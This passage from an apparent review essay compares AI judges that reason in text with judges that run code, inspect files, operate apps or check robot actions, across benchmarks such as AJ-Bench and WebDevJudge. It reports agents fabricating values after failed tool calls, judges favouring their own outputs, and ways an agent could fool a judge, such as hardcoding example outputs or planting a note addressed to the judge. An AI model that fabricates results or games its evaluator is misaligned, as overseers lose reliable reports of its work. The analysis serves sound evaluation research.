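| RM-R1 | Reasons in text | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| Think-RM | Reasons in text | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

Tools bring no consistent advantage in this table. TIR-Judge leads on two benchmarks, but two judges that only reason in text narrowly beat it on JudgeBench, and most of the other judges with tools do worse than all three text-only judges. The judges also differ in their underlying models and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of tools. The Themis scores are especially hard to interpret. Findeis and colleagues also tried Themis and got results no better than guessing. They note that its code tool needs ready-made tests, which ordinary answer pairs don't include, and that their own setup may have been at fault.

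The tools may not help more because fixed pairs seldom require outside evidence. This would be a stronger explanation than the one You and colleagues offer, which is that training on preferences and reasoning works well for fixed pairs. They also caution that such comparisons only partly capture a judge's ability to seek evidence. The results on chat and safety questions fit the stronger explanation, since Findeis and colleagues' system did not use its tools on almost three quarters of them. Even the results on planted factual errors fit it to some extent, because GPT-4o with good instructions got 78% of those pairs right without searching.

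It can't be the whole explanation, as the scores for mathematics and code show.

| Subset | TIR-Judge | Best text-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 91.9 | 83.9 |
| RM-Bench, code | 69.0 | 56.7 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 80.1 | 69.3 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 71.8 | 83.2 |
| JudgeBench, code | 70.7 | 71.4 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 60.8 | 67.5 |

Mathematics problems rarely need outside facts, yet TIR-Judge is 8 points ahead on one set and 11 points behind on the other. Its lead on RM-Bench is also larger for chat than for mathematics, although running code should help little in judging a conversation, so some of that lead probably comes from its training or its underlying model. A judge may well need outside evidence for the knowledge questions, but a code interpreter without a search engine can't supply it. A better test would sort the pairs by what a judge needs to decide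 them, then compare TIR-Judge with the same underlying model trained the same way but without the interpreter.

The code rows also show that a judge can sometimes do well without running anything. RM-R1 matched TIR-Judge on JudgeBench by reasoning about the programs in text, perhaps because a model can trace a short program by hand if it takes enough steps. But with the same approach it scored 13 points lower than TIR-Judge on RM-Bench, and the text-only judges in Findeis and colleagues' study did worse than guessing on competition problems. Reading code is evidently less dependable than running it, though the size of the difference depends on the programs. These were all short and self-contained, whereas a system like OpenAI's code reviewer must also consider how a change affects the rest of a large project.

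### When a script can check the same thing

Some requirements are precise enough for an ordinary program to check, so an AI judge can be compared directly with the program. In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?*, Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to modify antibodies under strict rules. One rule required the new protein to be the same length as the original. Another required two added cysteines (sulphur-containing amino acids) to be close enough in the predicted structure to form a bond. The researchers wrote programs to check every rule, then gave six AI judges the same measuring tools and had each make 1,900 pass-or-fail decisions.

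Five of the six judges matched the programs on every verdict they gave, although one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, refused to judge 12% of the cases. The sixth, GPT-5.6 Luna, caught every violation but raised some false alarms, with a precision of 94.6%. These models needed only written instructions, unlike GPT-4o in Findeis and colleagues' test. The instructions told them to base every verdict on a tool's measurement and to copy out the rule they were applying. Recent models are evidently very good at taking a measurement and comparing it with a stated limit.

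That is a narrow skill, because the researchers chose rules that the tools could measure. The judges also had the same tools as the programs, so an error in the predicted structure would mislead both and they would still agree. The comparison did not include judges without tools, but the agents that designed the antibodies were tested both ways. Three versions of GPT-5.6 satisfied every rule in 73% to 74% of cases without tools and in 99% to 100% with them. A judge without tools would have to make the same counts and estimates, so it would probably make mistakes too.

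Where a program can already check a rule, there is little reason to use an AI judge. The judge is more useful for rules that are hard to write as a program, such as whether a chess commentary explains the point of a move. Near-perfect agreement on protein lengths is weak evidence that the judge applies those rules well.

### Misreading and inventing tool results

The chess study includes cases in which a judge drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. One commentary claimed that after a black knight move, White "cannot prevent" the knight from going to the square b4. GPT-5.4 tried several replies for White and found that the knight could still legally move to b4 after each. It then marked the claim as false, although this evidence supported it. Gemini 3.1 Pro examined the pawn move that would guard b4, found that it would seriously weaken White's position, and accepted the claim.

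Hebbar and colleagues had the two judges grade the same commentaries by three models. The judges often disagreed, even though they had the same tools.

| Author of the commentary | Error rate according to GPT-5.4 | Error rate according to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.3% | 15.3% |

Each judge was more lenient towards its own commentary than the other judge was, which may reflect favouritism. The researchers also read individual cases and found that GPT-5.4 had rejected several valid claims by Gemini and accepted errors in its own commentary and DeepSeek's, which suggests that judging mistakes also played a part. Both judges ranked the three models' commentary in the same order, but the error rate for Gemini's more than doubled with a change of judge, so the tools still left a lot to the judge's interpretation.

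A judging system's layout can hide such mistakes. In Findeis and colleagues' system, the code interpreter may run many tests, but the model that makes the final choice receives only the interpreter's last conclusion. If that conclusion wrongly treats a failed test as a pass, the final model has no test output to check it against.

A judge's tool may also return nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied this problem in AI agents in general, not in judges. They asked an agent for an exact value, such as an account balance, and forced it to call a tool that returned nothing usable. An honest agent would report that the lookup had failed. With a typical set of instructions, 14.1% of the responses were dishonest by the researchers' definition, meaning that the agent either gave a value that the tool's output didn't support or made up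 a reason for refusing.

None of the responses were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and returned the word "REDACTED" in place of the value. The definition of dishonesty includes repeating garbled or redacted text as if it were the answer, so not all of these responses contained invented numbers. Most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer a recent model, but the main comparisons showed differences in the same direction for three other models.

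A judge could easily face the same situation. For example, a test program might finish without an error message because it found no tests to run, and a careless judge could report that everything had passed. Sethi and colleagues don't measure how often judges do this, but their remedy would be easy to try. When they told the agent to write a line before its answer stating whether the lookup had succeeded, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. A judge could likewise record whether each check returned a usable result before giving its verdict.

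### Honest mistakes and harder cases

The wrong answers in these comparisons were ordinary mistakes or errors that researchers had planted. None were written to fool the judge, and an answer that was might succeed more often against a judge with tools than against one without. For instance, a program could store the right outputs for the two examples in the problem statement and return zero for everything else. A judge that ran only those two examples would see a perfect result and miss the stored outputs, which are visible in the code.

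The older results may also be weak evidence about current models. The judges that Findeis and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the standard benchmarks were already too easy for them. A newer model would make fewer errors for the tools to correct, though it might also use the tools better. The best evidence that tools help a recent model as a judge comes from the chess experiment, which used 29 claims.

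Comparisons on finished answers also don't test the main reason to give tools to judges of agents, which is that a transcript may not show the state in which the agent left its environment. Researchers can use benchmarks such as AJ-Bench to measure how much seeing that state helps a judge.

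## Controlled comparisons on agent runs: inspecting files, databases and screens afterwards

Researchers can make the same with-and-without comparison for agent runs, which leave results such as files in a folder, rows in a table or a repositioned picture on a slide. One judge reads only the record of the run, while the other can also inspect these results.

### Reading an agent's project folder

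Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, made an early comparison of this kind. They wrote DevAI, which has 55 small programming tasks in AI development with 365 requirements in total. One task asks for a program that recognises emotions in speech, and its requirements include loading a particular dataset and saving the program's accuracy to a named file. Three coding agents built on GPT-4o attempted every task. Three of the paper's authors then marked each requirement as met or unmet and settled their disagreements through discussion, which took 86.5 hours altogether. Their agreed verdicts served as the right answers.

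The judge had eight modules. One mapped the project's files and how they depend on each other, one located the files relevant to a requirement, and one read them, including images and documents. Others searched the code, retrieved relevant passages from the record of the run, planned the next check and stored earlier verdicts. An "ask" module decided whether the requirement was met.

When both judges had the record of the run, this judge agreed with the human consensus on 87% to 92% of requirements, depending on the coding agent. A plain language model judge agreed on 69% to 72%. Because the agents failed most requirements, a useful baseline is a judge that always answers "unmet". It would have scored 78% on the weakest agent, MetaGPT, which met only 22% of requirements. That is well above the plain judge's 69%. On the other two agents, it would have scored only 55% and 57%.

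The researchers also added the modules one at a time, using the runs of a single agent, OpenHands.

| Modules in use | Agreement with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Ask only | 65.0% |
| + file map | 76.0% |
| + reading files | 82.2% |
| + locating files | 90.4% |
| + code search (then dropped) | 86.1% |
| + retrieval from the record | 90.2% |
| + planning | 88.5% |
| + memory | 88.0% |

Most of the gain came from reading files and finding the right ones. Search, planning and memory didn't help. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that the projects were too small to need search, and that a memory of past verdicts let one mistake lead to others. The later differences are small (90.4% and 90.2% differ by one requirement). The researchers also chose the final set of modules partly based on the same runs they reported, so the OpenHands score may be slightly too high.

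This judge inspected files but did not run the programs. The people it was compared with often didn't either. One reported judging code by eye, and another wrote in their notes that there was no need to run it. If a program looked right but crashed on launch, the judge and the human consensus could agree and both be wrong.

### Restoring the end of a run

AJ-Bench, by Shi and colleagues, is the largest comparison so far. It has 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs in three areas: web search, data systems (file folders and Postgres databases), and office software (PowerPoint, Word and Excel files).

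A judge can't inspect a folder that no longer exists, so the researchers rebuild it. They start from the task's original files or database and repeat the recorded run's actions in order. No language model takes part in this replay, so the actions stay the same unless an experiment deliberately changes them. They replay each office run on a separate virtual computer in the cloud. The judge starts its inspection after the last action.

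For the earlier customer database, replaying the run would mean loading the backup, sending the agent's delete command again and closing the connection. If the agent had forgotten to commit its changes, the replay would lose them too, and a query would still find the duplicates. But if a network failure had caused the loss, the replay might succeed where the original run had failed, and the judge would be inspecting the wrong result. Shi and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only office tasks that ended in the same state each time.

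The judge has 14 tools for files, 9 for databases and 15 for office software, including clicking and typing. One task asked the agent to find every date in 2024 mentioned in a folder of documents and list them in timeline.txt. The recorded run ended with "Task completed". The judge opened timeline.txt, compared its entries with the source documents, looked through other files for dates the agent had missed, and passed the run after 22 steps.

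Search tasks leave nothing to replay, so the judge uses a web browser to check the agent's answer item by item, usually starting from the pages the answer cites.

### Results by type of task

Two models judged every task both with and without tools. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, with successful runs as the positive class. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average of the 13 models that judged without tools. The last column, calculated from the published error rates, shows what a judge would score by passing every run.

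| Type of task (runs) | GPT-5-mini, without → with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, without → with tools | Gemini 3 Pro, no tools | Passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search (27) | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 | 72.7 | 64 |
| Deep web search (156) | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 | 81.3 | 80 |
| Files (129) | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 | 75.7 | 62 |
| Postgres (100) | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 | 73.2 | 64 |
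| PowerPoint (42) | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 | 76.1 | 67 |
| Word (24) | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 | 72.1 | 67 |
| Excel (38) | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 | 74.3 | 67 |
| Average | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 | 75.1 | 67 |

Tools raised both models' averages by about 13 points and improved the results in every row. The averages count each type of task equally, so the 24 Word runs count as much as the 156 deep searches. Weighting by the number of runs instead reduces GPT-5-mini's gain to about 9.5 points and raises DeepSeek's slightly, to 13.7.

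The size of the gain probably depends on how much the record already shows. A capable reader can often work out the result of a database command from the command itself. The record of an office task, at least as the paper prints it, is mostly mouse coordinates. In one run, the agent was supposed to move a picture to the right side of slide 2, and the record shows a drag between two points on the screen but not what was at either point. That would explain why GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint and less than 2 on Postgres, where the gain is small enough to be chance.

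In the table, GPT-5-mini with tools averaged 72.4, below Gemini 3 Pro's 75.1 without them. This doesn't support Shi and colleagues' claim that their judges with tools consistently outperform the best judges without them. DeepSeek with tools did beat Gemini on average, but Gemini beat both DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini on the file and Postgres tasks, where direct inspection might be expected to matter most. On these tasks, a strong judge can apparently compensate for much of the access it lacks. However, GPT-5-mini was using its lowest reasoning setting, and it reached 76.0 at the medium setting.

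Without tools, both models had a lower average F1 than a judge that passes everything (last column). Such a judge gets a misleadingly high F1, so balanced accuracy, where passing everything scores 50%, is a fairer measure. Calculated from the same error rates and averaged over the seven types, balanced accuracy rises with tools from about 61% to 73% for GPT-5-mini and from 65% to 75% for DeepSeek. Tools therefore help, but even with them these judges are far from reliable.

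### Catching failures or recognising successes

A judge can improve by passing fewer bad runs or failing fewer good ones. Passing fewer bad runs matters more if the concern is agents that claim work they haven't done. Shi and colleagues report both error rates in an appendix.

| Type of task | Judge | Bad runs passed, without → with tools | Good runs failed, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
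| Files | GPT-5-mini | 42% → 38% | 34% → 25% |
| Files | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Postgres | GPT-5-mini | 46% → 35% | 26% → 29% |
| Postgres | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| PowerPoint | GPT-5-mini | 14% → 16% | 67% → 29% |
| PowerPoint | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Excel | GPT-5-mini | 37% → 9% | 35% → 25% |
| Excel | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

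On PowerPoint, the whole gain came from judges accepting more of the successful runs. Without tools, they had rejected more than half of these, perhaps because they couldn't tell from the coordinates that anything had worked. On files, DeepSeek's F1 rose by 12 points, but it still passed about half of the failed runs. Excel is the clearest case of tools helping a judge catch failures.

*VeriCUA* (2026), whose verifier inspects the live machine after the agent stops, describes one run that other judges wrongly passed and one that they wrongly failed. In the first, the user wanted one video, but the agent recorded three clips. Two other judges passed it, while the verifier found all three clips in the device's media store. In the second, the agent queued media correctly, but the other judges failed it because only the app's own database could confirm the order. These are selected cases, so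 they don't show how often either error happens.

Some of the AJ-Bench gain may also come from the instructions, which differed between the two conditions. On office tasks, the judge without tools got a short, neutral prompt. The judge with tools got a much longer one, with instructions to trust clear signs on the screen, to care about the result more than the method, and to overlook problems if the main goal was achieved. These instructions would make almost any judge pass more runs. On search tasks, both judges had to reject any claim they couldn't verify, which is a harsher rule for a judge with no browser. In Findeis and colleagues' tests, better instructions alone helped GPT-4o a great deal on factual answers. AJ-Bench didn't test a judge with the long prompt but no live environment.

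### Errors by judges that had access

Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's remaining errors as a judge by cause and found that most came from mishandling evidence rather than failing to look for it. On file tasks, DeepSeek misread what a tool returned in 56% of the errors and reasoned badly from the right evidence in 37%. It skipped a necessary check or picked the wrong tool in about 7%. The Postgres figures are similar.

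One of the misreadings looks more like missing knowledge. An agent had to fix a computer vision program in which one layer expected 256 inputs instead of 512, but it changed something unrelated. The judge read the whole file and spent a long time on the agent's edit, but never checked the size of the layer.

Another error comes from a disagreement over what the task required. The agent was told to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, and it moved one copy from each pair and left the other in place. The judge found all seven pairs, considered the stricter reading, and decided that the agent's version was defensible. The script that set the label required every copy to be moved. Many people would side with the judge, and inspecting the folder can't settle which reading is correct.

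A stranger failure occurred in a task where the agent had to rename a file to answer.html and never did. The judge checked and reported that the file didn't exist, but the system recorded a pass. Shi and colleagues suggest that the judge ran out of space before giving its verdict or that the software picked up the wrong piece of text.

### More turns, more reasoning, more images

With DeepSeek as the judge, allowing more turns with the environment, from one up to 32, raised its scores on files and all three office programs. The first few extra turns helped most, and long inspections helped more on Word and PowerPoint than on the others.

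Increasing the amount of reasoning raised scores less reliably. GPT-5-mini averaged 72.4 at the low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without extended reasoning and 77.1 with it.

For office tasks, the researchers also varied how the judge saw the screen. It could use screenshots, the accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a text description of the items on the screen and their positions, used by programs such as screen readers.

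| Program | Judge | Accessibility tree | Screenshots | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | GPT-5-mini | 76.3 | 69.8 | 77.3 |
| PowerPoint | Gemini 3 Flash | 90.5 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| Word | GPT-5-mini | 72.2 | 76.9 | 54.5 |
| Word | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 91.7 | 66.7 |
| Excel | GPT-5-mini | 81.9 | 82.9 | 92.3 |
| Excel | Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 85.7 | 90.0 |

Having both was best for Excel and by far the worst for Word. Shi and colleagues attribute the Word result to noise and redundancy in the combined material. There were only 24 Word runs, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but both models show the same pattern.

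The software that connects the judge to its tools also affects its scores. When the researchers rebuilt the judge in ReAct, a common design in which a model writes out its reasoning before each action, DeepSeek's PowerPoint score rose from 83.1 to 95.2, while GPT-5-mini's fell from 76.3 to 64.9. On broad web searches, GPT-5-mini scored 51.1 with ReAct, almost 10 points below its score without tools, even though the paper describes both designs as consistently better than judging without tools.

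Four more models judged three types of task each, and tools helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on files fell from 69.8 to 62.7. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the four, gained only 2 points on files and 4 on broad searches, but 12 on PowerPoint. As models improve, tools may help less where the record of the run is readable but still help a lot where it is a string of coordinates.

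### Trees of checks on cited web pages

In AJ-Bench, the judge decides what to inspect. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which supplied AJ-Bench's deep search tasks, plans the checks in advance. It has 130 tasks in which an agent must search the web at length and cite its sources. Each task has its own judge, a program that works through a tree of small checks. The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603.

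Suppose the task is to find five pieces of furniture within a total budget. At the bottom of the tree are yes-or-no checks, such as whether a wardrobe is wide enough. A language model first extracts the claim and its link from the agent's answer. A second call to the model then compares the claim with the text and a screenshot of the cited page. The results pass upwards by a fixed rule, where s(v) is the score of a node v:

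- s(v) = 0 if any critical child of v scores below 1
- s(v) = the average score of the non-critical children, if every critical child scores 1
- s(v) = 1 if all the children are critical and all score 1

If the budget is critical, an answer that stays within it scores 0.6 when three of the five pieces meet their requirements. An answer that goes over budget scores 0, even if every piece meets its requirements. Some checks also run in order, so the judge doesn't check an author's email address if the agent has found the wrong paper.

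To test the judges, a person who had not helped to build them repeated 720 of the bottom-level checks, covering two answers to each of 15 tasks. The person and the judges disagreed on 35, a raw agreement of 95%. An experienced developer of the judges then reviewed the 35 cases with that person and attributed 27 to human error. Another arose because two sources gave different years. The remaining seven were mistakes by the judges, which means they were correct on 99% of the 720 checks. In four of the seven, the judge had the right page but couldn't see the fact because it was in a section that stays folded until someone clicks on it.

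The 99% is probably a little high. The developer reviewed only disagreements, so a mistake that the person and the judge both made would count as correct. The 99% is also a rate per check rather than per answer. If the seven errors were all in different answers, almost a quarter of the 30 answers contained one, though not every error would change the final score.

Even so, this is far better than the general-purpose judges did on AJ-Bench's deep searches, where DeepSeek with a browser still accepted 36% of the bad items. The two studies used different answers and labels, so their results aren't directly comparable, but breaking the job into small checks very likely helps. Building the tasks and their judges took at least 1,000 hours of human work, and each new task needs a new tree. *Mind2Web 2* also doesn't test the judge without access to the pages, so its results don't show how much that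 access contributes.

### Fixed checks on the same runs

When the final state is available, a script can often inspect it as well as a model can. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 runs of agents using desktop software. Scripts that read the application's state matched human verdicts on 113 runs, while a language model judge that picked out and read the relevant steps of the record matched on 95. The judge did badly when the evidence was off the screen, such as when a terminal had scrolled past an important message. The scripts had better evidence and also didn't need to interpret it, so the comparison doesn't show how much each advantage mattered. Testing a model with access to the same state would help separate them.

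A good log can make inspection unnecessary. In *Gaia2* (2026), the agent can change its simulated environment only through recorded actions, so the verifier compares those actions with a reference list and ignores any that only read information. It requires exact matches for things like ID numbers and uses a language model to compare free text. On 450 labelled runs, it agreed with the labels 98% of the time, more often than judges that relied on a language model alone. However, someone has to write the reference list first.

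Evaluators can also miss errors if they check only the final state. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that verifiers do worse on long runs if they see only the last screen or a small, fixed number of screens, because the important change may come at any point. In a case from *VeriCUA*, an agent's final answer read well and two of three judges passed the run, but a map 18 steps earlier had shown a closer park than the one the agent recommended.

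### Cases the tests leave out

To keep its tests repeatable, AJ-Bench excludes web tasks whose answers change quickly, such as those about prices and travel, and office tasks where pop-ups made the result unstable. It also excludes ambiguous tasks, subjective tasks and the hardest data tasks. All these kinds of tasks are common in real work.

The labels also favour a particular kind of judge. For data systems, Shi and colleagues set the labels with scripts that read the same final state as the judge with tools. The scripts would still label a run a success if the agent had looked through private files on the way to a correct result. For broad web searches, the labels come from a majority vote of six language models, so a high score there partly reflects agreement with other models.

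Only two models judged all 516 runs with tools, and both are now old. The mix of runs is also artificial, because the researchers kept up to three successes and three failures for each data task so that judges would see plenty of both. If an agent rarely failed, the same error rates would make a larger share of rejections wrong. For example, if 5% of an agent's file tasks went wrong and DeepSeek kept its rates from the table above, DeepSeek would reject about 11 of every 100 runs, and only two or three of those would be real failures.

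The agents in AJ-Bench were trying to do the tasks, not to deceive the judge. Their failures were ordinary ones, such as an unrenamed file or the wrong bug fix, yet DeepSeek still judged half of the failed file runs successful. An agent that knew a judge would open timeline.txt could make that file look right, or leave a note in the folder addressed to the judge.

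## Tests in which the judge operates the product or enters the environment

Suppose a company asks an agent to build a web page where staff can merge duplicate customer records. A judge can read the source code and look at the page, but neither shows for certain what happens when someone presses the "Merge" button. AJ-Bench's judges mostly had to find evidence that already existed in a folder or database. In the tests in this section, the judge has to create the evidence by using the software or provoking a reaction, or wait for it while a robot finishes a movement.

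### Clicking through generated software

*You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes AppEvalPilot, a judge for apps that AI systems write from scratch. A language model first turns the app's requirements into about 15 to 20 test cases. The judge then carries out each test on the running app with simulated mouse and keyboard input, using screenshots and the accessibility tree to navigate. Finally, it compares the actual result with the expected one and records a pass, a fail or "uncertain".

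The researchers tested the judge on 49 apps built by Lovable, a service that generates apps from a description. Three professional software testers ran the same test cases by hand, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs 92% of the time. Five other systems that can operate a screen agreed with the testers 60% to 76% of the time. The testers also scored each app against its list of features, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.85.

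The 92% covers only the tests the judge generated, so it doesn't count faults those tests missed. The judge's errors also seem to be mostly lenient. AppEvalPilot marked 74% of the test cases as passed, while human testers marked 65%. If the judge was wrong on only about 8% of cases, nearly all of its mistakes must have been passes for things that didn't work, unless the two averages weight the apps differently.

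For comparison, Bian and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the source code of the same apps and, separately, the appearance of their screenshots. On average, these scores were about 2.8 and 3.3 times as far from the human scores as AppEvalPilot's. But this comparison is unfair to the judges that didn't click, because they rated code quality and page appearance, not whether each feature worked. A judge that read the code might have done much better if it had been given the same list of features.

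Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *WebDevJudge*. They wrote 502 checks, each with a web page's code, something to try on the page and the expected result. One judge operated the page with UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to use graphical interfaces, while two others only read the code. The counts in this table are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Judge | Broken features passed (of about 223) | Working features failed (of about 279) | Accuracy |
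|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 42 | 83 | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 97 | 28 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading the code | 114 | 18 | 73.7% |

Clicking didn't make the judge more accurate overall, but it changed the kind of mistakes it made. The two judges that read the code often found lines that looked relevant and assumed that they worked. The clicking judge passed fewer than half as many broken features as either of them, but it rejected far more working ones, often because it couldn't operate the page properly. It may still be the better choice for catching agents that claim to have finished work they haven't, but it's a bad choice for training an agent, which would lose reward for 83 features that worked.

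UI-TARS-1.5's accuracy here is almost the same as the 75% that an earlier UI-TARS model scored in Bian and colleagues' study. The two sets of tests differ, but the similar scores suggest that AppEvalPilot's much better result comes from more skilful planning and operation, not just from being able to click.

Li and colleagues also had judges choose the better of two web pages, or call a tie, in 654 pairs. The judge that clicked through the pages agreed with the experts 60.6% of the time. GPT-4.1, which saw the code and an initial screenshot, agreed 60.9% of the time when it scored each page alone and 70.3% when it compared the two directly. Comparing the pages directly therefore helped more than operating them one at a time. Human agreement was 84.6%.

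Judges that don't run the software can also be too strict. In *OCTAVE* (2026), which tests AI-written browser games, people who played the games found 75.9% of 241 requirements satisfied, but a judge using Astra passed only 46.9%. It failed 81 requirements that the players had passed, and passed 11 that they had failed. The researchers attribute this to the difference between judging source code and watching the game, though only one person assessed each game. Even so, the judge ranked eight game-building systems in almost the same order as the players did. Its scores may be good enough for ranking systems but not for deciding whether a particular game works.

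### When a click does nothing

If the judge clicks "Merge" and nothing happens, the button may be broken or the click may have missed it. The clicking judge in *WebDevJudge* tended to attribute its own failures to the page. In *GUITester*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in agents that were supposed to report defects in Android apps. In one app, a "Clear Completed" button didn't remove completed tasks. Some agents looked for another way to remove them and never reported the fault, probably because their training rewards finishing the task. Others assumed that they had clicked in the wrong place.

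Gao and colleagues address this by using separate models to notice a problem and to explain it. After each action, one model checks only whether something unexpected happened and, if so, stops the test. A second model then uses screenshots with the click positions marked to decide whether the app or the operator was at fault. A planner also adds small experiments so that the agent doesn't just take the shortest route through the app.

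The test used 143 tasks built around 26 real defects. With the same model operating the app and three tries per task, F1 rose from 33.4 to 48.9. The system still found fewer than half of the defects, and only about half of its reports were correct. Every task led through a defect, so the test can't measure how often the system would report a defect in an app that works.

A more informative verdict would show where a test broke down. *GUITestScape* (2026) records separately whether the tester reached the faulty part of the app, triggered the fault and detected it. Two human annotators agreed on these labels at least 95% of the time. *WebCompass* (2026), whose judge controls a real browser, discards any score that isn't supported by a screenshot, test result or console log. With rules like these, a judge that never reached the "Merge" button would have to report that it didn't get there, not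 that merging failed.

A script can also operate the product. In *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), AI agents build games and label which objects are the player, the hazards and so on. The evaluator's scripts then press the keys and read positions, collisions and health directly from the game engine. This can reveal, for example, that spikes look right but don't hurt the player. The scripts also repeat each run without pressing any keys, and the game earns no credit if that run still reaches the goal.

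These scripts had a balanced accuracy of 92.6% on human-labelled behaviours in 100 games, compared with 78.4% for a model that watched videos of the games. But scripts only check for what their writers expected, so *GameAnything* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) combines them with an AI playtester that explores the game and can run into failures nobody had listed.

### Looking again

A judge that can act can often see information it would otherwise miss. It can scroll, wait for a message to appear, or open collapsed sections like those that hid facts from the judges in *Mind2Web 2*. However, it may still misread what it sees.

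This perceptual gap can be very small if the question is narrow. In *State World Models* (2026), a judge answered two fixed multiple-choice questions about each of 102 video clips. It matched the majority of human raters on 91.2% of the clips for one question and 86.3% for the other. Agreement among people was 90.2% and 80.7%, respectively, so a better view could have helped the judge only a little.

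Judges do somewhat worse on longer recordings of play. *PlaySuite* (2026) had four video models mark which of nine milestones a player had reached in each of 60 gameplay videos. The models agreed with human annotators 78% to 84% of the time, and one with 27 billion parameters did no better than a related one with 9 billion. The six annotators also disagreed with each other about how far the player had got, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Adding the best model as a seventh annotator lowered the score only to 0.61. Some of the models' apparent mistakes in reading the videos therefore reflect uncertainty about what the videos show.

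*GenOlympiad* (2026), which grades AI-generated images, tested a model with and without a step called evidence grounding. On 117 questions, the model agreed with the human majority 80 times when it answered directly and 107 times with the added step, which removed almost three quarters of the disagreements. The researchers chose these questions because they needed this step, so the average benefit over all questions would be smaller. The questions were also about still images, where the judge doesn't have to catch an event as it happens.

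None of these studies had one judge grade the same live pages with and without the ability to zoom or look again, so the size of the remaining gap on screens is uncertain. More views can also worsen results, as they did on AJ-Bench's Word tasks. Scripts can avoid the need to look by reading the state from the game engine, as those in *SWE-Game* do. But engine data doesn't show whether a page looks cluttered, so *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends scripts for checking a game's rules and tested model judges for its presentation.

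### Robots and the missing exit code

A robot that closes its gripper may be holding the cup, the rim of the cup or nothing, and it gets no equivalent of the exit code a computer program returns, showing whether it succeeded. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system that uses a language model to choose a robot's actions and runs a judge after every attempt to handle an object to check whether it worked. The judge sees the current camera images and a description of what the scene should look like if the action worked, but not the first model's reasoning or its claim of success.

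The judge returns a verdict of success, failure or still in progress, with its evidence and, for a failure, a likely cause. In one case, it reported that a bottle was still on the table because the robot had stopped too far away. The robot can then move closer before trying again.

Wang and colleagues use a short calculation to show why the judge's accuracy limits the whole system. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, α the chance that the judge is right about it, and k the number of attempts allowed. An attempt ends the step successfully with probability pα. The robot tries again whenever the judge reports a failure, rightly or wrongly, which has the probability

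r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

The remaining possibility is a real failure that the judge passes, after which the robot moves on with the step undone. Adding up the chances of success on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

p* = pα(1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹) = pα(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r)

If p is 0.8, α is 0.93 and the robot gets five attempts, then r is 0.242 and p* is about 0.981. A task with five such steps succeeds with probability 0.981⁵, or about 91%, compared with 0.8⁵, or about 33%, without a judge. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

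| Accuracy of the judge | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| No judge, one attempt per step | 33% |
| 50% (guessing) | 28% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 93% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

A judge that guesses is worse than no judge. Extra attempts cannot raise p* above pα/(1 − r). With a 93% accurate judge, this limit is 0.982 per step, and five attempts nearly reach it.

The researchers measured the 93% on 90 moments from runs on three robots, with 30 taken after a success, 30 after a failure and 30 partway through an action. The judge was right about 84 of them. All six mistakes were false reports of success, two on failures and four on unfinished actions.

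The formula doesn't cover unfinished actions, which could matter a lot. For some types of robot control, the judge checks an action repeatedly while it is under way. If it wrongly reports success at 13% of those checks, and the errors are independent, three checks would cut short about 35% of movements. The sample is small and real errors may not be independent, but 91% looks optimistic for these actions.

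The formula also leaves out the effect of earlier attempts on later ones. Wang and colleagues think it therefore understates the benefit, since a robot that knows why it failed can change its approach. It can also overstate the benefit, because a failed grasp may knock the cup off the table. In real trials, Thea had the highest success rate at all three levels of difficulty, and its lead over the other systems grew as tasks became more complex. These results fit the argument but don't isolate the judge's contribution, because the systems also differed in how they planned and chose actions.

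### Provoking a situation

Some behaviour never appears in a log because nothing in the run prompted it. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* addresses this problem in a life-simulation game about a family of five, where AI systems control the characters. Game designers wrote 32 criteria, such as whether a character reacts believably to an insult or fetches the coffee it promised. If nobody insults the character during a run, a judge reading the log can't tell whether it would react believably.

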